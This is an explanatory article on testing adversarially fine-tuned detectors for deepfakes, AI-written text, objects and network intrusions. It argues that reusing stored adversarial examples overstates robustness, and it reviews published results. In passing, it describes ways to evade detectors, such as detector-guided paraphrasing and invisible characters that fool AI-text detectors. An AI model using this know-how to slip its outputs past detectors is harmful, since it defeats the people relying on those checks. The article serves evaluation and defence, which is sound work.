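# Re-attacking adversarially fine-tuned detectors: how to tell whether robustness was achieved

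## Detectors, attacks and adversarial fine-tuning

A detector is a machine-learning model that identifies a particular kind of unwanted input. Schools use detectors to find text in essays that a language model wrote, social platforms use them to find deepfakes (pictures and videos in which AI has altered or invented a person), and companies use them to find break-ins in network traffic. An attacker can alter an input until the detector misjudges it, often with changes too small for a human to notice. Developers usually respond with adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the detector further on inputs that fooled it, with the correct labels. They then test it again. How much a good result proves depends on how the testers made the inputs for the new test.

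### Scores, errors and budgets

Most detectors compute a score $f(x)$ for an input $x$ and flag the input if $f(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen by whoever runs the detector. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, uses this form, with the score as the probability that an image is generated. *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content* (Zhou, He and Sun, 2024) uses it for text, with 0.5 as an example threshold. Object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture, score many boxes per image. Hiding an object means suppressing every box that covers it, so the US standards institute NIST (2025) rates object detectors as harder to attack than ordinary image classifiers.

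A detector makes a false positive when it flags a genuine input, and a false negative when it passes a fake or malicious one. Moving the detection threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Many testers therefore set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of genuine inputs, as *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) does for detectors of network attacks.

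The attacker normally wants a false negative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that in malware detection, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. False positives still matter to the people they affect. Shill and Nandi (2026) inserted invisible characters into human writing in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, and one detector flagged 98% of the documents at a threshold that should have flagged 1%.

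A test must also limit what the attacker may change. Otherwise, the attacker could swap the deepfake for a real photo, and the detector would be right to pass it. Testers call this limit a perturbation budget. For images, it usually caps the change to each pixel. Under a budget of 8/255, no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For text, Zhou and his co-authors let their attack replace at most 40% of the words and added checks on grammar and meaning. For network traffic, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* allows changes only to 42 connection features that an attacker can control. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, as long as the program still does its damage.

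### An attack and the example it returns

People use the word "attack" loosely for two things that this subject has to keep apart. In the strict sense an attack is a procedure. It takes a detector and an input and returns a changed input:

$$x' = A(f, x)$$

The result $x'$ is an adversarial example. It stays within the budget, and if the attack has worked, $f(x') < \tau$. The procedure is a search: it makes a change, uses $f$ to check which way the score moved, and continues from there. When the search stops, the resulting example is a file that anyone can store, publish and run any detector on.

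The output of $A(f, x)$ depends on the detector $f$, so the same procedure run on the same picture with a different detector will generally return a different $x'$. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) make this explicit in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* by labelling each example with its source detector, the one the attack used. The target is the detector they then test the example on. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, attacked each of them on the same 2,000 manipulated images under a budget of 8/255, and tested every example on all 60. Their attack success rate is the share of fakes that the target caught before the attack and passed after it.

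With AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, the average success rate was 99.78% when source and target were the same detector and 7.21% when they differed. The second figure alone could therefore give a false impression of robustness. Examples made on other detectors can also be harmful despite the low average. When Mamede and colleagues checked whether any of the examples from the other 59 sources fooled a target on a given image, the success rate rose to 91.90%.

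### Who consults what

An attacker's access to a detector determines how the attack can use it. With white-box access, the attacker knows the detector's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change the input to lower the score fastest. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and sometimes cannot do even that. Some query attacks need the score and others only the verdict, and according to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers grant it because they want to know the worst case.

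An attacker who cannot attack the target directly can use a surrogate, a stand-in detector. The attacker builds examples with full access to the surrogate and hopes they transfer, meaning they also fool the target. The surrogate can be a published detector or a copy that the attacker trains on the target's verdicts, as Zhou and colleagues did.

Attacks transfer inconsistently between detectors. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, used projected gradient descent, a gradient attack with many small steps, and measured success as a share of all attacked images. Their examples fooled the source detector 99.6% of the time and detectors of other designs, trained on the same data, 89.8% of the time. The 89.8% transfer rate is far above the 7.21% in the other experiment, which also concerned deepfakes.

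Many ways of altering an input, such as compression, cropping, blurring and general-purpose paraphrasing, make no use of the detector. Such a fixed transformation, $T(x)$, does not depend on the detector $f$, but it can still make the detector miss many more inputs. In Shill and Nandi's tests, swapping about a fifth of the words for synonyms cut the share of AI texts that the detector Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which real attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

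Still, a search usually does much more damage than random noise under the same pixel caps. Eddoubi and colleagues compared the two by the relative drop in AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake image above a random genuine one. Random noise lowered the detectors' AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9%. The search lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8%, even though it used only other detectors and not the one under test.

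Paraphrasing shows a similar split. In Shill and Nandi's tests, a single pass through the paraphraser DIPPER lowered Binoculars' detection rate only from 74% to 68%. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, found that simple paraphrasing made AI text easier for two detectors to catch, while paraphrasing guided by another detector cut their detection rates by 64% and 99%.

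After changing a detector, a tester needs to rerun only the attacks that use the detector. Suppose the developers turn $f_0$ into $f_1$. Compressing an image still gives the same file, because compression never involved $f_0$, so a stored set of compressed images is as fair a test of $f_1$ as it was of $f_0$. A paraphraser with some randomness will give different wording, but of the same kind. An attacker facing $f_1$, however, would compute $A(f_1, x)$, and a stored set of adversarial examples contains only $A(f_0, x)$.

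A few attacks are hard to classify. A universal perturbation is one pattern that an attacker computes from many images and can then add to almost any other. Adding it is as mechanical as compression, but the attacker used a detector to find it and can search again when the detector changes. The same is true of a paraphraser trained on a detector's scores, so both belong with the attacks that use a detector.

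### How adversarial fine-tuning works

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a finished detector $f_0$ and goes roughly like this:

1. Run the attack on $f_0$ with inputs whose true label is known, and keep the examples $A(f_0, x)$ that it returns.
2. Give each example its correct label. A deepfake that passed as genuine is still a deepfake.
3. Mix the examples with ordinary training data, so that the detector does not get worse at its normal work.
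4. Continue training from the parameters of $f_0$. The result is $f_1$.

Adversarial fine-tuning procedures vary. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) fine-tunes a language model that looks for vulnerabilities in code. The training data contains vulnerable functions, attacked versions of vulnerable functions with the same label, and 500 harmless functions. Zhou and colleagues alternated between attacking and fine-tuning their detector for ten rounds. After each attack, they added 80% of the resulting texts to the training data and kept 20% for evaluation.

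*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes a version that uses a fixed set of 6,000 adversarial images. The researchers labelled these images as fake, added them to the detector's original training set, and raised their weight in the training loss from 1.2 to 3 during the first ten passes through the data. They then chose the best model by a combined score in which accuracy on the same 6,000 images counted for 40%. The final detector would be expected to do well on these images, because the researchers used them for both training and model selection.

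At every training step, min-max training searches for new adversarial examples against the current detector, then trains the detector on them. Fine-tuning on a fixed collection instead uses examples found by attacking $f_0$ and does not update them as the detector's parameters move away from $f_0$. Min-max training requires far more compute because it runs an attack at every step.

The term "adversarial training" covers both training on adversarial examples generated along the way and training on a fixed set. NIST reserves it for the first, in which developers generate examples iteratively as training proceeds. Serrano and colleagues use it for training new detectors from scratch on a premade set of 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. Their procedure is not fine-tuning, because it does not start from an existing detector, but it resembles adversarial fine-tuning in the way that matters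 here, since the examples do not change as the detector does. Readers therefore have to check the training procedure to know which method a paper used.

### The disputed inference

After fine-tuning, developers often reason as follows: $f_1$ catches the examples that fooled $f_0$, therefore $f_1$ is robust.

The premise is often true, but the conclusion does not follow, because adversarial examples depend on the detector used to create them. The conclusion seems natural because the same reasoning works in ordinary testing. If a spam filter misses a kind of message and, after retraining, catches fresh messages of that kind, it has improved, because those messages would have been the same whichever filter was running.

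"Robust" is also a much stronger word than "catches these examples". Carlini and colleagues give a common definition, the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $L$ measures how wrong the detector is, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between the original and the changed input, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The maximum runs over every permitted change, and it is a new maximum for each detector. For realistic models nobody can usually compute it exactly, so testers estimate it by attacking the detector in question. A stored example $A(f_0, x)$ is only one of the permitted changes, so for any input

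$$\max_{x'} L(f_1(x'), y) \;\ge\; L(f_1(A(f_0, x)), y).$$

A large loss on the right-hand side proves that $f_1$ is not robust, but a small one does not bound the left-hand side from above. Eddoubi and colleagues likewise say that failing their stored benchmark shows a detector lacks robustness, while passing it is a favourable sign but not proof of robustness.

Some papers treat high accuracy on adversarial inputs as evidence of robustness. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025), on networks inside vehicles, defines "robust" accuracy as accuracy on adversarial data, without saying which detector the data must fool, and reports about 99%. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 94.5% accuracy on traffic perturbed by a one-step gradient attack, and takes this to show resilience to adversarial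 attacks. *Droid* (2025), on detecting AI-written code, reports that a detector trained on evasive samples finds over 90% of such samples, and concludes that the training enhances robustness. Any of these conclusions may be correct, but the percentages cannot establish them unless we know how the testers made the inputs. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) is more careful. Retraining lowered the average attack success rate on its traffic detectors from 0.56 to 0.25, but the paper claims an improvement only "under the evaluated attack set".

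Fine-tuning might teach the detector to recognise a trait shared by everything the attack produces, in which case a new search would also fail. This has to be tested, and the stored examples cannot show whether it has happened. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets the standard that when developers modify a defence after an evaluation, the attacker in the next evaluation must know about the new version. Fine-tuning is such a modification, so the next attack has to use $f_1$ in its search.

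## Find out which detector the test attacks were built against

A results table normally names the attack and the detector under test. Finding out which detector the attack used to build the test inputs often takes more work, and a good result is hard to interpret without that information. The paper may give it elsewhere or not at all.

### Four questions for every number

Take any number in the table, for example "attack success after fine-tuning: 5%", and look for the answers to four questions:

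1. Which attack produced the test inputs, and under what budget?
2. Which detector judged them? This is the target detector.
3. Which detector did the attack consult? This is the source detector.
4. If the source and the target have the same name, do they also have the same parameters?

Readers can easily forget the last question because fine-tuning changes a detector's parameters but not its name. If a paper calls a detector "Xception" both before and after fine-tuning, a reader who sees that Xception was attacked and tested will assume that the attack was built against the fine-tuned version, when it may have been built against $f_0$.

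The best places to look are the description of the test data and the captions, where useful search terms include "surrogate" and "generated on". Counting can help when the text is vague. If testers fine-tune ten detectors and attack each one again in three ways, they produce 30 new sets of adversarial inputs. If they mention only three sets, they must have tested all ten detectors on the same files. If the paper still doesn't show which detector the attacks were built against, the right entry is "unclear", and the number cannot count as the result of a re-attack.

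From these answers, a reader can tell which kind of test produced the number. In this table, $A$ is an attack whose examples were used in fine-tuning, $B$ is an attack not used in fine-tuning, and $g$ is any detector other than $f_0$ and $f_1$.

| Test | What $f_1$ has to judge | What it means if $f_1$ does well | What it means if $f_1$ does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-example test | $A(f_0, x)$ or $A(g, x)$ | $f_1$ resists these particular examples | $f_1$ is not robust |
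| Other-attack test | $B(f_0, x)$ or $B(g, x)$ if stored, $B(f_1, x)$ if newly built | The resistance extends to $B$, but only to old examples of it unless $B$ consulted $f_1$ | $f_1$ is not robust |
| Re-attack test | $A(f_1, x)$ | This search, at this strength, mostly fails on $f_1$ | $f_1$ is not robust |

The kinds can overlap. For example, a set of $B(f_0, x)$ is an other-attack test made of stored examples. It is weaker than it sounds because, although the attack is new to $f_1$, it was run only against $f_0$.

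The source of the input affects how much a good result counts, but a failure counts regardless, so the last column is the same in every row.

### "White-box" examples from before the training

The 89.8% transfer rate above comes from a deepfake study by Serrano and colleagues, who describe their test sets precisely enough to answer all four questions. They first trained one ordinary detector of each of five designs (Xception, UCF, RECCE, SPSL and SRM) on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and manipulated face videos. They call these detectors the nominal models.

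They then ran three attacks, PGD, FGSM and FPBA, on each nominal model under a budget of 9/255. PGD is the projected gradient descent attack described earlier. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step along the gradient. FPBA, designed to fool detectors of AI-generated images, also works on an image's frequency patterns. With five detectors and three attacks, Serrano and colleagues built 15 adversarial test sets from each of two deepfake collections, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF-V2, and added a clean set for each. They trained no detector on Celeb-DF-V2.

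Next they retrained every design under eleven recipes that mixed adversarial examples into the training data, and tested all the resulting detectors on the same 32 sets. Their reported total of 1,920 evaluations confirms this, because it equals twelve versions of five designs tested on 32 sets. Attacking each of the 55 retrained detectors with all three attacks would have required 165 new adversarial sets for each collection.

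In the case that the authors label "white box", training on PGD examples reduced the average attack success rate from 85.7% to 20.2% of attacked images. (Their text sets the 20.2% beside 99.6%, but 99.6% is the rate for PGD alone, whereas 20.2% is an average over the three attacks. The matching starting point is 85.7%.)

The white-box label fits the first of these two numbers but not the second. Serrano and colleagues count a case as white-box if attacker and defender share a dataset and an architecture, though elsewhere in the paper they give the usual definition, which also includes access to the parameters and gradients. The test of the nominal models meets both definitions, because the attack used the same Xception that then classified the examples. After retraining, the examples still came from the nominal Xception, but an Xception with different parameters classified them. No attack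 computed a gradient of the retrained detector. In the table's notation, $f_1$ classified $A(f_0, x)$, while a white-box attack on $f_1$ would have used $A(f_1, x)$.

Serrano and colleagues trained these detectors from scratch, but the adversarial training data, rather than the new parameters alone, probably explains most of the fall. PGD examples fooled even detectors of other designs 89.8% of the time, so an ordinary Xception retrained on clean images from a new random start would very likely have failed on the old examples too. Serrano and colleagues did not run that control. The retrained detectors did learn to handle the old examples, and an attacker who holds only an old copy of such a detector would have a harder time. These test sets don't measure how the retrained detectors would perform against an attacker who holds the new copy.

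The paper's per-detector results show what the detectors learned. The next table averages the attack success rate in the same-design case over the five detectors.

| Adversarial examples in training | Tested on PGD | Tested on FGSM | Tested on FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |

Each recipe nearly eliminated the attack it included, but the other two still succeeded between about 30% and 52% of the time. Serrano and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors learn the artefacts of one attack without becoming resistant to others. When they trained on all three attacks together, the average success rate dropped to 1.1%. They attribute this low rate to the test examples, which came from attacks already seen in training and were built against detectors of the same architecture.

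Another clue is in the PGD row, where FGSM images fooled the PGD-trained detectors 31.1% of the time and PGD images almost never did. PGD is an iterated version of FGSM, so it should do at least as well when both attacks search the same detector. If both had searched the retrained detectors, this result would suggest that something had gone wrong with PGD. The simpler explanation here is that neither attack searched those detectors, which had trained on images like the ones in the PGD test set.

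Serrano and colleagues also ran proper tests on unseen attacks by leaving one attack out of training at a time. The table below again covers the same-design case.

| Attack left out of training and used for the test | No adversarial training | Trained on the other two attacks | Trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPBA | 85.8% | 35.7% | 1.8% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 29.7% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 29.7% | 0.1% |

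Training on two attacks clearly helped against the third, but it left a gap of roughly 30 percentage points between an attack the detectors had trained on and one they had not. Developers who report only the last column would miss that gap. All of these examples came from the nominal models, so even the middle column measures resistance to stored examples.

On the second collection, most recipes made matters worse. With Celeb-DF-V2 images and a source of the same design, the average success rate was 53.0% without adversarial training. It rose to 58.4% after PGD training, to 66.1% after FGSM training and to 59.1% after training on all three attacks. Only the two recipes based on FPBA alone lowered it, to 47.5% and 49.5%. With sources of other designs, the rate rose from 55.8% to 59.9%, 66.0% and 60.8% under the first three of these recipes. (The paper also prints a derived "mitigation rate",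 which is positive for PGD training here although attack success went up. The raw rates are safer.)

Part of the 53.0% is ordinary error, since the denominator includes images that the detector would have misjudged even without an attack. Ordinary error is unlikely to explain the increase, though, because adversarial training slightly improved the detectors' AUROC on clean Celeb-DF-V2 images, from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfitted to the adversarial artefacts in their training data. This bad result is stronger evidence than the good ones, because failure on old adversarial examples is enough to show that a detector isn't robust, without searching for new ones.

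### An object-detection table with an unclear source

The second case involves actual fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two object detectors already trained on the COCO image collection, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, on attacked images from another collection, VOC2007. They tested the detectors on separate VOC2007 images.

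Object detection needs its own measure, usually mean average precision (mAP), because a detector can miss an object, mislabel it, misplace it or report one that isn't there. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. In this study, the boxes' shared area had to be at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object, such as "dog", and mAP is the mean over all classes. The defender wants a high mAP but a low attack success rate.

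The three attacks that matter most here are OSFD, EBAD and CAA. OSFD distorts the image features that a detector relies on, which can make it miss objects, mislabel them or detect objects that aren't there. EBAD and CAA are designed to make the detector mislabel objects. The numbers after their names are strength settings. EBAD's number caps the change to each colour value, on the 0 to 255 scale, while CAA's limits only the change in each step of the search. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP in percent.

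| Fine-tuned on | Clean images | CAA 10 | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.8 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

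Fine-tuning on OSFD images appears very successful. It raised the detector's score under OSFD from 6.6 to 69.1 and lowered its score on clean images by 2.3 points. Fine-tuning on CAA images gave partial protection, raising the score under OSFD to 53.0. Winter and colleagues conclude that robustness to weaker attacks does not carry over well to stronger ones. The carry-over was smaller still for Faster R-CNN. OSFD examples generated from Faster R-CNN lowered that detector's score to 3.4. Fine-tuning on OSFD raised it to 67.4, but fine-tuning on CAA raised it only to 38.0.

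Fine-tuning on a mix of attacks helped. The detector fine-tuned only on OSFD scored 53.5 under the strongest EBAD setting. Replacing a quarter of its training images with EBAD images raised that to 64.8 and barely lowered its score under OSFD. The paper attributes this to the different aims of the two attacks, which force the detector to learn features that are robust to both mislabelling and misplacement.

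All of this depends on which inputs the fine-tuned detectors were tested on. The first two of the four questions are easy to answer, because the table's columns list the attacks and its rows list the targets. There are three places to look for the source, which is the detector the attacks were built against.

In their passage on training data, Winter and colleagues say they generated the adversarial examples "in a white-box configuration on the tested detector", so that the attack would fit the model they were defending. They used these images for fine-tuning, so the attack targeted the detector as it was before fine-tuning.

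The paper evaluated the fine-tuned detectors "against the same set of attacks as in Section 3", which measures attacks on undefended detectors. This could equally mean that it reran the same attack procedures on each new detector or that it reused the same images.

The captions name YOLOv3 as the model that EBAD targeted and give the source for OSFD, but they don't say which version of YOLOv3. Neither the text nor any caption states that test images were regenerated on the fine-tuned weights. The fourth question therefore has no answer, and the correct entry for these numbers is "unclear".

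The ambiguity doesn't affect the column where YOLOv3 is tested on OSFD images made with Faster R-CNN. There, the mAP rose from 22.4 to 69.8 after OSFD training, which is a transfer result whichever version of Faster R-CNN was used.

Computing time gives a hint about the rest. The paper reports that EBAD takes 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84, so 1,000 new OSFD images would take about 12 hours. The full results cover 24 fine-tuned versions of YOLOv3 and 24 of Faster R-CNN. Generating 1,000 new OSFD images for each YOLOv3 version alone would have taken about 12 days on a single graphics card of the kind used for the timings. The laboratory had a supercomputer and could have done this, but one would expect the paper to mention it.

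### Warning signs in the numbers

When the text leaves the source unclear, the numbers themselves sometimes point to an answer. The YOLOv3 table contains two such signs.

**Ordinary fine-tuning appears to make the detector robust.** Winter and colleagues included a control, a YOLOv3 fine-tuned only on clean VOC2007 images. Its mAP was 48.7 under EBAD 10, compared with 22.0 for the original model, and 28.0 under CAA 10, compared with 12.3. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the domain gap between the COCO images on which the detector was first trained and the VOC2007 images in the test. On their account, a detector better adapted to the test domain is harder to push into mislabelling.

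That may be part of the explanation, but another possibility is that fine-tuning simply changed the weights. If the test reused stored EBAD images, the search had fitted them to the original YOLOv3, and any further training could make them less effective without making the detector harder to attack.

Two details favour this second explanation. First, clean fine-tuning left the mAP on clean images unchanged at 75.8, whereas a detector that had adapted better to VOC2007 might have improved there too. (Faster R-CNN did improve, from 79.3 to 80.4.) Second, clean fine-tuning more than doubled the mAP under EBAD 10 but raised it only from 6.6 to 8.3 under OSFD. This difference fits the explanation because EBAD repeatedly queries one chosen detector and stops once its image fools that detector, so many of its images may only just work, while OSFD transfers much better between detectors.

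This evidence doesn't settle the question, and both explanations could be true. Rerunning EBAD on the detector fine-tuned on clean images would distinguish them. If the mAP fell back to around 22, the apparent gain came from the change in weights, but if it stayed near 48, the domain gap would be the better explanation.

While choosing attacks for their benchmark, Winter and colleagues found that TOG, an older gradient attack, worked far better on one implementation of YOLOv3 than on another. It reduced the first from an mAP of 78.72 to 1.88, but the second only from 75.84 to 59.47. Neither had been defended. If the second had been a fine-tuned version of the first, it would have appeared to gain 57 points under attack, and the obvious conclusion would have been that the fine-tuning worked. Winter and colleagues dropped TOG from the benchmark because it transfers so poorly.

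This is also why a control like theirs is useful. The row for clean fine-tuning shows that more than half of the rise from 22.0 to 70.0 under EBAD 10 also appeared when the training contained no attacks. Without that row, a reader would have credited the whole rise to training on EBAD 50.

**The detector scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones.** The version fine-tuned on OSFD scored 73.5 on clean images and 73.9 on CAA 10. The version fine-tuned on EBAD 50 scored 68.7 on clean images, 69.4 on CAA 10 and 70.0 on EBAD 10.

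An effective attack on those detectors should not allow this. The budget always permits the attacker to change nothing, so the worst permitted input is at least as bad for the detector as the clean one:

$$\max_{x'} L(f_1(x'), y) \;\ge\; L(f_1(x), y)$$

An attack that uses $f_1$ can return the original image if it finds no harmful change. If the attacked images are easier than the originals, the attack did worse than leaving them unchanged. A difference of 0.4 points could be chance, and mAP is not exactly the quantity these attacks are designed to worsen. But even a tie would mean that the attack had no effect on this detector.

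The likely reason is that these detectors trained only on attacked images, so slightly distorted pictures had become their normal input and clean ones were a little unfamiliar. This explanation works well if the test images were stored. If the attacks were built against the fine-tuned detectors, they must have failed badly, and we would need to know why before drawing any conclusion about robustness. In either case, 73.9 does not estimate how well the detector would hold up against someone attacking it.

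### Surviving another detector's examples

Stored examples can be a realistic test, as developers sometimes argue, because a real attacker often has no access to the detector and must rely on transfer. But a transfer test covers only one pair of source and target detectors, and a different source can completely change the result.

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, attacked four detectors of generated images using PGD with a budget of 8/255. One, UnivFD, is a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a large pre-trained image model. Its AUROC on clean images was 91.4%. Attack images built against another CLIP-based detector reduced this to 18.0%, but those built against DRCT-ConvB, which uses a different kind of network, reduced it only to 80.5%. The target, attack and budget were the same in both tests. A developer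 who used DRCT-ConvB to build the test attacks would have reported that UnivFD was moderately robust.

Corvi, another of the four detectors, looked even stronger. On Synthbuster, one of the three test collections, its AUROC was 100.0% without an attack and between 94.0% and 96.3% on PGD examples made against each of the other three detectors. Across all three collections the drop was larger, from 85.4% to between 60.9% and 76.4%, but Corvi still resisted the attacks better than most. Mavali and colleagues then ran PGD on Corvi directly and found that its resistance to transferred examples did not mean "inherent immunity".

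Eddoubi and colleagues give exact figures for a version of the same detector that they retrained on their own data. They used PGD with a budget of 16/255 for every attack and changed only the detector the attacks were built against.

| Source of the examples | Corvi's AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.99 |
| Each of five other detectors, one at a time | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| An older detector with a similar design | 0.06 |
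| All six other detectors together | 0.13 |
| Corvi itself | 0.00 |

The attack changed both real and generated images, so an AUROC of 0.00 means that the detector ranked every attacked fake below every attacked real image. Testing Corvi only with an attack built against any one of five other detectors would have made it look robust. An attack built against a sixth detector, which shares most of its design with Corvi, defeated it. So did an attack built against all six together, without using Corvi.

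Adversarial examples made against one CLIP-based detector transferred well to other CLIP-based detectors but hardly at all to Corvi and its older relative. Examples from every source detector left at least one target almost unharmed. Yet when Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of the seven detectors directly, none kept an AUROC above 0.05. Whether a detector survived a transferred attack therefore depended largely on how closely it was related to the source detector, and survival was very little evidence that it would withstand a direct attack.

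A defence experiment by Mavali and colleagues is a good example on which to practise the four questions. They replaced the CLIP model inside UnivFD with a version that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned, and trained a new classifier on top. Under PGD attack, the AUROC was 0.1% for the ordinary UnivFD and 76.5% for the more strongly protected version. On clean images, it fell from 91.4% to 84.4%.

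Mavali and colleagues write only that they tested the defended detectors against the same attacks as before. The 0.1% almost certainly comes from a direct attack on UnivFD, because examples made on the other detectors never brought the figure below 18.0%. The 76.5% is impressive if they ran PGD on the defended detector, since that would be a re-attack. It is a much weaker result if they reused examples made on the ordinary UnivFD. They present the defence as a preliminary showcase, which is fair while the source of the attack examples is unknown.

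### What stored examples are good for

Stored examples are still worth including in tests because they can prove that a detector fails and they take little effort to reuse.

RAID, an image benchmark, is designed for this kind of use. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked 24,000 real and generated images with three methods under three budgets, which gave 216,000 adversarial images. Each attack targeted seven detectors at once, to find changes that would also fool other detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues call the result a "necessary, not sufficient" screen.

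At a budget of 16/255, RAID images reduced the AUROC of a recent detector called DDA from 0.93 to 0.34, although DDA was not used to build them. This proves that DDA fails under attack, and its developers could not object that the attacker had unrealistic access to it. Another detector that was not used to build the images, based on the image model DINOv2, went only from 0.85 to 0.73. RAID cannot show whether this detector is harder to attack or has less in common with the seven source detectors, as Corvi had little in common with most of its sources.

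Testers can show that a detector fails without access to its internals, so they can test commercial products too. Mavali and colleagues built adversarial examples against their four research detectors and submitted 200 images to HIVE, a commercial detector, through its public web page. HIVE's average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 76.6%, and the company confirmed the finding.

Eddoubi and colleagues needed eight hours on one graphics card to run their attack on the seven detectors, and then less than an hour to test each detector on the resulting images. Because testing is so quick, a stored set of attacked images makes a good regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back. A team that retrains its detector every month can run the same images each time and see whether the new version misses fakes that the previous one caught.

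The team should keep the original images in such a set alongside the attacked ones, so that it can tell an attack's effect from ordinary error. It should also record which detector each attack was built against. It must keep the set out of the training data, or the test will measure what the detector has memorized instead of its robustness.

File handling can also affect the results. Winter and colleagues found that an attack called AFOG reduced the mAP of the object detector DETR to 13.23. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, the mAP went back up to 66.56 without any change to the detector. Eddoubi and colleagues checked for a similar problem by comparing their raw data with the same images saved as PNG files, and the AUROC differed by at most 0.01.

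Running the stored set first can also save work, because a re-attack takes more effort. If a newly fine-tuned detector fails on the stored set, the developers already know it is not robust and can postpone the re-attack until they have a version that passes.

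## Why the same attack works again after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on stored adversarial examples lowers a detector's loss on those examples, but robustness requires a low loss on every input the attacker could produce. The training objectives for these two aims can differ widely.

### Two training objectives

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the detector during training, and let $\delta_0(x) = A(f_0, x) - x$ be the change that the attack made to $x$ when it searched $f_0$. Leaving aside the ordinary data that developers mix in, fine-tuning on fixed examples means solving

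$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x+\delta_0(x)),\, y)\right].$$

The change $\delta_0(x)$ does not depend on $\theta$, because developers compute it once, before the fine-tuning begins.

Min-max training instead minimises the worst-case loss defined earlier:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes that the budget permits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their training method on this formula. They pointed out that if the largest loss within the budget is small, no permitted change can fool the model, so no attack within the budget can succeed. A low value of the fixed-example objective does not guarantee this, because it covers only one change per input.

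The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) use Danskin's theorem to justify training on examples rebuilt at every step. Under the theorem's conditions, the gradient of the largest loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the input where that loss is largest. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, but min-max training still steadily lowered the loss under attack in the 2017 experiments. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) applies a related idea to AI-written text by updating an attacker and a detector together.

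### A stored example gives only a lower bound

The loss at a stored example cannot exceed the largest loss within the budget, so testing $f_1$ on stored examples gives only a lower bound on its vulnerability.

Enlarging the test set doesn't show whether a detector is robust. In ordinary testing, the average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the loss to expect in use, but Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the loss under any particular attack is biased downwards as an estimate of the worst-case loss. A developer who moves from a thousand stored examples to a million measures this lower bound more precisely but learns nothing about how far it is from the worst-case loss. Uesato and colleagues call that gap the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

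Uesato and colleagues also tested a defence that had won a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. It used a network trained to clean up adversarial images before they reached an ordinary classifier. Its developers' "white-box" test built adversarial images against the classifier alone, ignoring the cleaning network. In a replication of that test, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the defended classifier still labelled 75% of images correctly. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

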